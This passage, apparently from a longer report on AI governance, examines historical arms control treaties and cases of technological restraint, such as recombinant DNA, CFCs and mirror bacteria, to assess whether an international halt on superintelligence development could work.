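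The declaration failed within a year of the start of the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth recount that in January 1915 Germany fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, but the gas liquefied in the cold and had no effect. On 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the French lines, killing or injuring about 6,000 soldiers. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. The British used chlorine themselves a few months later. By 1918 the two sides had fired 66 million gas shells, yet gas accounted for only about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths.

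In the Second World War, by contrast, all the major powers had gas but hardly used it in battle. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned its use again, but Scharre and Lamberth give more weight to experience. By 1939 governments knew that gas would not win a war and that the enemy would retaliate with gas. They had not known this in 1915, when Germany also feared that France would field an effective gas first. False reports in American newspapers about a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear.

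This history fits the no-substitute claim, since restraint lasted only after armies had learned that ordinary explosives worked about as well as gas. It is a weak test, though, because both agreements restricted only the use of gas and left governments free to develop and store it. Also, nobody at The Hague in 1899 could have said whether gas had a substitute, because its effects as a weapon were still unknown.

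### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty is harder to reconcile with the claim. In 1922 five great powers agreed to stop developing larger battleships, which most admirals then considered the decisive weapon at sea. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five powers would build almost none for ten years. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each that it had ordered only months before.

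The great powers limited their warships without inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a British Admiralty view that inspecting the number of ships and the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary", because nobody could be in real doubt about either. A large warship took years to build, usually in the open. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could watch for that. Britain would not admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France or Germany to find out.

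Navies had partial substitutes for bigger battleships. They built cruisers up to the permitted 10,000 tons and turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. More basically, a battleship's main task was to fight other battleships, so no navy needed a 48,000-ton ship if its rivals had none. A government that wants a weapon mainly because its rival might have one may not need a substitute if the rival gives it up too, a possibility that Emery-Xu and colleagues do not discuss.

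Many Japanese officers resented having three-fifths of the American allowance. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left the treaty at the end of 1936, as its terms permitted. In 1937 it began building the battleship *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid the shipyard. The US Navy did not learn the true size of the ship's guns until after the war, which suggests that the Admiralty had been a little overconfident. Even so, Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding back competition in large warships for more than a decade.

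### Bombs in orbit and defences against missiles

The Outer Space Treaty is an easy case for Emery-Xu and colleagues. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the superpowers had largely lost interest in doing by 1967. A missile launched from land can reach another continent in about half an hour at any time, whereas a bomb in orbit can strike only when it passes near its target. The treaty also restricts deployment but not development. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rivals can see deployment more easily and respond to it more quickly. When the Soviet Union tested a weapon that would travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit, American officials decided that the treaty did not cover it. The treaty has largely held since, although in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

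The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, allowing the United States and the Soviet Union 200 interceptors each, later reduced to 100. Its supporters feared that a country able to shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), however, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

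Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the defences available at the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States left the treaty once the technology began to look viable. Their source for the first claim is a history published in 2022, fifty years after the negotiators made their decision.

They also describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, but Article V forbade the parties to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers as well. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a sceptical study from a hawkish American think tank, overstates the restrictions by saying that the treaty prohibited American research on missile defence. Laboratory research and the development of fixed land-based defences remained legal, and the Reagan administration spent billions of dollars on research while the treaty was in force.

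Whether missile defence had a substitute is debatable. Each superpower relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent an attack, but unlike a defence, retaliation saves nobody once the missiles are in the air. If "substitute" covers any other way of feeling secure, the claim that missile defence had one becomes much easier to defend but much less informative.

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of attack by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty required a departing party to name the extraordinary events behind its decision, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

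Dodge observes that the withdrawal did not set off the arms race many had predicted, and that the two countries instead signed the Moscow Treaty, which cut their offensive forces. They signed it in May 2002, a few weeks before the withdrawal took effect. Later events are less favourable to Dodge's argument. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences.

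### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts development as well as production and stockpiling. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the great powers gave up little by signing it, because germs might infect the attacker's own side and nuclear weapons were a better means of mass killing. British analysts of the period thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". This is better evidence than a historian's later verdict because it comes from officials who were deciding what their country needed. A ban also suited the nuclear powers because it denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

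The convention has no inspections. Its parties did not believe inspectors could verify compliance, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they signed anyway because they did not consider a violation a critical threat.

The Soviet Union was building a new biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat.

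Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Soviet violation as a sign of how weak the convention was, but it also complicates their explanation. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still spent heavily on biological weapons. Perhaps Soviet leaders thought these weapons could do something nuclear ones could not, in which case the two governments disagreed about whether there was a substitute. Or perhaps Soviet leaders agreed that nuclear weapons were good enough and cheated anyway because they were unlikely to be caught. If so, having a substitute may persuade a government to sign a treaty but does not ensure that it will comply.

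Diplomats later tried to add inspections, but the negotiations failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

### The missiles of the INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. The United States responded in 1983 by sending cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles to its European allies. A Pershing II fired from West Germany could accurately hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes.

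In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The two governments also promised not to produce or flight-test any more, which made it very hard to develop new ones.

Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases and watched the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years, each country also kept a team living beside a missile factory in the other, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the factory. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements.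 Under one of them, the START treaty of 1991, inspectors also visited American and Soviet bases, though Emery-Xu and colleagues list only satellites and similar means for it.

The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on the INF Treaty in good part because they had substitutes for the missiles it banned. The treaty still allowed missiles of the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft, and the Soviet Union could aim its intercontinental missiles at Europe. The missiles that the two countries destroyed carried only a few per cent of their nuclear warheads, so each could still destroy the other.

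But the substitutes were imperfect. Each government wanted the treaty partly because the other was giving up weapons it could not entirely replace. Soviet leaders, for example, feared that the Pershing could destroy their command centres before they had time to react. Removing the Pershings would have gained them little if American submarines could have done this equally well.

Substitutes also don't explain why the two countries reached an agreement in 1987. Both already had submarines and intercontinental missiles when negotiations began in 1981 and when the Soviet delegation walked out in 1983, so something else must have changed between 1983 and 1987.

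Coe and Vaynman think the perceived risk of inspection explains the difference between the two rounds of talks. They argue that in the first round, inspections intrusive enough to reveal cheating would also have exposed too many other secrets. In the second round, the risk looked mild. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and was much more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to admit foreigners. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, the uncertainty that follows a change of leader can itself make arms control possible.

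The details of the inspections support Coe and Vaynman's argument. In early 1987 American negotiators proposed a right to inspect almost any site at short notice. By August, when it seemed that the Soviets might agree, American officials had begun to worry about Soviet inspectors in their own factories, and they settled for a list of named sites. The Votkinsk factory was a particular problem because it also made a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked like the SS-20's. The Americans could X-ray enough of the container to tell the two missiles apart, but not enough to study the whole design.

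The treaty lasted 32 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so there were no inspectors to settle the matter. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built a large force of such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019. McNamara sees the treaty's end as one result of a wider geopolitical breakdown.

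Both countries have since returned to these missiles, so the substitutes that had seemed adequate in 1987 evidently no longer did. In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

### Chemical weapons under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for a ban on developing a technology with civilian uses. It came into force in 1997, and all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to it. They may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The ban covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

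The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial factories as well as military sites, including in the United States and China. Scharre and Lamberth report that by 2022 governments had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks under the organisation's supervision. The United States destroyed the last of its stocks in July 2023, completing the destruction of declared stocks worldwide.

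Chemical weapons had military value. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the threat of gas alone forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas. But a modern army can protect itself from most of the harm, and great powers could deter attacks with nuclear weapons and hit targets more reliably with accurate conventional ones. Much of the American stock was also old and leaking, and in 1985, eight years before the convention, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of it.

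The convention does not refute the no-substitute claim, because gas was replaceable and no longer very powerful. As with the INF Treaty, though, the existence of substitutes does not explain the timing. The superpowers had nuclear weapons for forty years while keeping tens of thousands of tonnes of gas, and they agreed to destroy most of it only in 1990, as the Cold War was ending.

Great powers accepted intrusive inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but on terms that protected them. A government can cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter. American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Any party may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another party's territory, but none ever has.

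These gaps matter because routine inspections mostly check what governments choose to declare. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons against its own people.

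### Substitutes or inspection?

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals can agree to arms control only if inspection reveals enough to expose cheating but not so much that it helps an enemy to attack. In most cases, no level of inspection meets both conditions. Their explanation does not mention substitutes. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

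Their mathematical model also shows where substitutes might come in. In the model a state keeps an agreement only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer the state for complying, which the state loses if its cheating is discovered. G is the state's gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the secret work.

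Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 10 and k is 1. These numbers are hypothetical. If the weapon has a good substitute, acquiring it might be worth only 40:

(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 40 − 1

τ ≥ 22%

If nothing else does the same job, it might be worth 100:

(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 1

τ ≥ 89%

In the first case, it is enough for a rival to catch a quarter of all cheating. In the second, it has to catch nine-tenths, which probably requires giving inspectors access to nearly everywhere, and governments refuse that kind of inspection.

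This explains the record better than substitutes alone. It accounts for the Washington treaty, which limited a very valuable weapon that was hard to hide, and for the failure to limit aircraft in the same years. It also explains why the INF Treaty became possible when attitudes to inspection changed. On this view, the lack of a substitute is a practical difficulty rather than a fixed barrier, and great powers could give up an irreplaceable weapon if they could catch nearly all cheating without exposing their other secrets.

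The model leaves out many factors, including relations between the two governments. Wan and colleagues found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and concluded that such agreements need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". The strategist Keith Payne, who is much less sympathetic to arms control, makes a similar point in the foreword to Dodge's study. He thinks arms control can advance only when hostility eases, so treaties follow better relations rather than create them.

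The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, while they were supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Relations had improved, but the two countries were still deeply hostile. They did not have to trust each other much, because each could check the other's compliance by satellite.

### A small number of cases

The no-substitute claim is about weapons that are both powerful and irreplaceable, and there have been very few. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, and submarines and bombers might also count. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to restrict how navies used submarines and to protect cities from bombing, but both attempts broke down in war, as Scharre and Lamberth describe. Those attempts were mostly rules about use, though, and only nuclear weapons have prompted serious proposals to stop development altogether.

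A run of three failures is weak evidence. Suppose that great powers really had a 20% chance of agreeing to give up any weapon of this kind. The chance that they would fail all three times is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

The chance would fall below 5% only if there were at least 14 such weapons and arms control had failed for all of them. Arms control is also rare for weapons that have substitutes. The lack of a precedent is a good reason to expect an agreement on an irreplaceable weapon to be difficult, but it cannot show that one is impossible.

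Hindsight weakens the evidence further. Once governments have given up a weapon, a historian can nearly always find another that they used in its place, and can point out that the abandoned one never won a war. If a weapon is judged weak or replaceable because a treaty succeeded, and vital because a treaty failed, then the claim that great powers give up only weak or replaceable weapons is true by definition. Emery-Xu and colleagues avoid this problem for biological weapons by citing the opinions of British analysts at the time, but they do not avoid it for missile defence.

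A fairer test would define "powerful" and "replaceable" in advance. A researcher could judge how powerful a weapon was by what military staffs requested and what governments spent before negotiations began. A weapon would count as replaceable if war planners could have assigned its targets to another weapon within a few years. By that test, the battleship was certainly powerful in 1922, and the Pershing II was only partly replaceable in 1987. Neither is a clear exception, because the naval powers kept their existing battleships and the Soviet Union and the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

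The nuclear test ban is a slightly closer precedent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 never entered into force, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Yet for more than 25 years after 1996, none of the five permanent members of the Security Council carried out a known nuclear explosion. This held back new designs for the most powerful weapon there is. Dodge regards American restraint as a mistake and says that rivals have active testing programmes. But the ban left all five states with warheads they had already tested, so none had to do without nuclear weapons.

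### What would refute the claim

A counterexample would need at least two rival powers that could each build the weapon. Their own officials must have said beforehand that it might decide a war and that nothing else they had, or could soon get, could replace it. The rivals must then have stopped developing it, not just limited its numbers or promised not to use it first. They must also have kept to the agreement for years while they were still rivals, with some way of knowing that the other side was complying.

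No agreement so far meets all of these conditions. Reagan and Gorbachev probably came closest at Reykjavik in October 1986, when they discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its research on space-based missile defences to the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused because he wanted the defences as insurance against cheating, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

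## Technologies left undeveloped, and how AI compares

A record made up of treaties misses many of the times that people chose not to develop a weapon. Diplomats negotiate treaties about weapons that somebody intends to build. When engineers drop an idea early, or a minister quietly cancels it, there is nothing to negotiate.

### Restraint that nobody remembers

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been collecting cases of technologies left undeveloped. In an online description of the project, he counted about 160 candidates and warned that many needed much more research. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.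 Governments began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember new weapons and failed treaties but often overlook cancelled projects. Even when they remember one, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to finish it.

The known record is so small that a few forgotten cases could matter a great deal. The three known weapons that arguably had no substitute were nuclear weapons, submarines and bombers, and great powers built all of them. If historians found two more such weapons that great powers had chosen not to build, the rate of restraint would rise from none in three to two in five.

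Secrecy, by contrast, inflates the count of abandoned technologies. In 1978 a historian could reasonably have listed biological weapons as something the Soviet Union had given up, although it was secretly expanding its programme.

A more serious problem is that many abandoned ideas were not worth pursuing. Smaller bombs could have destroyed most of the targets for Teller's bomb. Early electric cars had batteries that stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, though Maas attributes their decline to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine. Maas accepts that governments often stopped because a project looked too expensive, unworkable or redundant, and finds only a few cases in which worries about risk, treaties or public opinion seem to have been decisive. Historians would still need to investigate which of the 160 candidates were examples of restraint.

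The abandoned nuclear programmes are the most relevant of Maas's cases, because nobody doubted that the bomb worked. Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, even though its most likely enemy, the Soviet Union, had thousands of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not fully explain decisions like this. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". But most of the countries that stopped were small or medium-sized, and many could hope for American protection, so their decisions are a poor guide to what the United States or China would do.

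### Valuable technologies that people slowed down

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a related argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists several technologies with obvious economic value that people have pursued far more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. In one of her examples, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

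Grace adds that progress can stall even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people commonly think.

These examples are good evidence that not every profitable technology is inevitable, but weaker evidence that a worldwide halt is possible, since slowing a technology is much easier than stopping it. In a comment on a forum copy of Grace's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that its proposals seemed very different from one another, and that not all of them would really slow AI down. Restraint in one country may also leave others free to continue. American companies started almost no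 new nuclear power stations after the 1970s, but France and later China built dozens.

Grace answers that countries with quite different cultures often become cautious about the same technologies without any agreement between them. The best examples are in biology.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

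The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and proposed that research proceed with safeguards suited to each experiment's risk, according to a timeline from the National Academies. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned many of their principles into rules for the research it funded. The day those rules were issued, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated banning the work altogether, which would have stopped it at Harvard and MIT, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) recounts. The city instead temporarily paused the riskier experiments and then wrote its own safety rules.

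Officials soon loosened the federal rules as laboratories gained experience and the dangers failed to appear. A revision in January 1980 relaxed the containment requirements for some experiments with one laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The whole episode probably delayed the field by two or three years at most.

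Supporters of a halt can fairly point out that this is how a conditional halt ought to end. Scientists stopped, looked for evidence of danger, and resumed when they found less than they had feared. But they could look safely by putting suspect DNA into weakened bacteria inside a sealed laboratory, whereas nobody yet knows how to test a superintelligence safely.

A military rival, the Soviet Union, did stand to gain from recombinant DNA. Its secret weapons programme was adopting genetic engineering in the same years, and later used it to make antibiotic-resistant germs. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, but the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The moratorium therefore worked among researchers who had little reason to break it, but did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme.

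### Cloned and edited babies

Restraint has lasted much longer in human reproductive cloning. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning to produce a baby. Governments tried to negotiate a worldwide treaty but disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born.

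Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace considers germline editing one of the most notable cases of restraint, because governments have held back without any explicit agreement, even though edited children might make a country more competitive.

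But no military rival would gain much for a long time. A cloned soldier would have the original's genes but none of the training, and would take eighteen years to grow up. Nobody knows how to edit an embryo to produce a brilliant general. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have their embryos tested instead, so most lose little from the restriction. Even so, commercial interest is growing. In 2025 a San Francisco company raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

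### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows that governments can give up a technology already in wide use. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later decided to phase them out completely, and every country has now joined the treaty.

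The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, and later helped them pay for the change. Private firms mattered too. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, at first resisted regulation but came to support international limits as it developed replacements it could sell.

Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China acted against illegal producers. Air sampling cannot detect an illegal AI training run.

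A military rival had almost nothing to gain by keeping CFCs. Armed forces relied on halons, related chemicals that put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but the Montreal Protocol let them keep using existing stocks. The treaty is therefore a strong precedent for overcoming commercial resistance to a ban, but a weak one for overcoming fear of an enemy.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are now trying to prevent the development of mirror bacteria, a technology that does not yet exist. Many molecules in living things could come in either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that few natural enemies could keep it in check. They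 thought building one was at least a decade away.

The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless strong new evidence shows it to be safe. In debates about AI, this would be called a halt. Several of the scientists had once hoped to build mirror cells. They would still allow research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs.

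An army would gain little from mirror bacteria, which could infect its own country as easily as the enemy's, although a reckless government might still want them as a threat. This makes them the closest parallel to the claim that an AI race is suicidal. But restraint has required little sacrifice so far, since no company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria and nobody was close to making them. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap.

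### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the most famous case of a country turning away from a weapon it already had. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted who could make guns. In a popular 1979 book, the writer Noel Perrin described how the country had given up the gun and gone back to the sword. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists the episode as a 250-year ban.

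Later historians have disputed how far Japan gave up firearms. David Howell, for example, describes how farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals. Samurai continued to study gunnery, and lords kept guns in their castles. "Ban" is probably too strong a word for what seems to have been tight control of production and long neglect of the gun as a weapon of war.

The shoguns' domestic rivals would have gained from better guns, but the shoguns had defeated them and watched them closely. No foreign power seriously threatened to invade. Even on Perrin's account, Japan neglected the gun during a long peace, and its rulers hurried to acquire modern weapons when warships from a stronger rival, the United States, arrived in 1853.

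### How AI compares

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that AI creates different incentives from recombinant DNA. They quote Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who wrote in 2021 that no earlier technology had been dual-use, easy to spread and potentially very destructive all at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that some biotechnology also seems to fit this description, but agree that the combination is rare.

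| Feature of AI | Earlier technology for comparison | Effect on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Large civilian value | CFCs | Harder |
| Private firms lead development | CFCs | Harder if firms resist, easier if they cooperate |
| Software copies freely | No close match | Harder once a model exists |
| Military value grows by degrees | Aircraft | Mixed |
| Advanced chips come from few suppliers | Enriched uranium | Easier while it lasts |
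| Loss of control could harm the builder | Mirror bacteria | Easier if governments believe it |

Halting AI development would mean giving up civilian benefits that are hard to separate from the dangers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium, so a treaty can permit one and forbid the other. But the same AI system might help one scientist design a medicine and another make a poison. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours, they found 40,000 candidates, many predicted to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

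Customers had to stop using CFCs, but MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using today's AI models. People may find it easier to forgo a better product they have never used than to give up one they rely on, though investors who have paid for the next generation of models will find it hard to forgo them.

Private companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to figures in Klyman and Piliero's article. Companies lobby against restrictions and look for loopholes, but a government can regulate a company on its own territory much more easily than it can stop a rival state's secret military laboratory. Companies may even ask for limits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a call in July 2026 for an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. This resembles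 DuPont's change of mind, except that DuPont had replacements to sell. An AI company under a halt could sell its existing models and specialised tools, but these would probably earn it less than a superintelligence that worked as promised.

None of the earlier technologies was nearly as easy to copy as software. A country that wants to give another a nuclear programme must move reactors, fuel and scientists, and spies may notice. A download is much harder to detect, and Klyman and Piliero observe that many models only one generation behind the frontier are freely available. Easy copying is a much bigger obstacle to non-proliferation than to a halt on training, although one successful violation of a halt could let many people obtain a banned model.

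An AI system could harm its own builder, as mirror bacteria could. This danger favours restraint only if the builder takes it seriously. Biologists who had hoped to build mirror cells changed their minds when they saw the evidence. Many AI developers have heard the warnings about superintelligence and are still trying to build it.

### Whether nuclear weapons are the wrong model

The remaining two features, chips and the gradual growth of military value, are central to a dispute about comparing AI to nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for governing AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

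Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, which for nuclear technology is plutonium and enriched uranium. Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come close, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it.

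The contrast with uranium is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack a plant to enrich it. About a dozen countries have such plants, while only one company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, so in that respect chips are easier to control. Horowitz and Kahn's argument is stronger when applied to the future, because a bomb will always need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

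Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons in its military value. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. They compare AI instead to engines and aircraft carriers, whose value depends on how well they perform. This difference makes a halt easier in one way, because governments can tolerate a little cheating if a slightly better model brings only a slightly stronger army. It also makes a halt harder, because there is no obvious place to stop and each further step offers some advantage.

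Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be an exception, giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". If so, AI's gradual growth in value before then offers little reassurance, because the final step would create a strong incentive to cheat. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to work through bodies that already set standards for particular uses, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such standards could make AI safer in aircraft and hospitals, but would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

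Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, gives a general reply to critics of the nuclear comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly. Chips, for instance, emit no radiation for a detector to find, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. But many of the works use nuclear policy without treating it as a template. They borrow ideas such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the ambitious plans of the 1940s to show that serious people have considered bold proposals before. It is also useful to learn that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

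This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but Horowitz and Kahn could accept all of it and still oppose a non-proliferation treaty for AI. Haydn Belfield (2025) disagrees with them more directly in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation regime that would build on existing chip export controls. Whether it could work depends largely on how long the supply of advanced chips stays concentrated.

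Horowitz and Kahn may be right that chip controls provide only a few years. That could be enough for a short pause to improve safety research, but it would not be enough for a halt lasting decades unless governments used the time to agree on something more durable.

### What past restraint can show about AI

Restraint lasted longest when a military rival had little to gain from the technology. Governments kept to the ban on CFCs fairly well and have avoided cloning people, but the Soviet Union used genetic engineering for weapons while its scientists discussed safety abroad. Advanced AI has obvious military uses, and companies expect it to make them very rich. Maas, who wants people to be less pessimistic about restraint, concedes that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past, such as a long wait before anyone can make a profit.

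In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, doubts that governments could sustain a halt for several decades, because many actors might be able to build dangerous AI, new leaders might withdraw from an agreement, and limits on research into algorithms are hard to verify. The pause on recombinant DNA experiments lasted only seven months, so it did not face any of these problems for long.

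None of this makes a halt impossible. These are a handful of well-known cases, and historians may have missed others. Countries also sometimes reach unprecedented agreements. In 2009, the Montreal Protocol became the first United Nations treaty ratified by every country.

Which precedent applies also depends on what governments believe about AI. If they come to see superintelligence as most biologists see mirror bacteria, fear of a rival will give them much less reason to build it. If they see it as a better kind of aircraft, they will probably leave it unrestricted, as they left air forces when they limited battleships in 1922.

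## Handing control to an international authority

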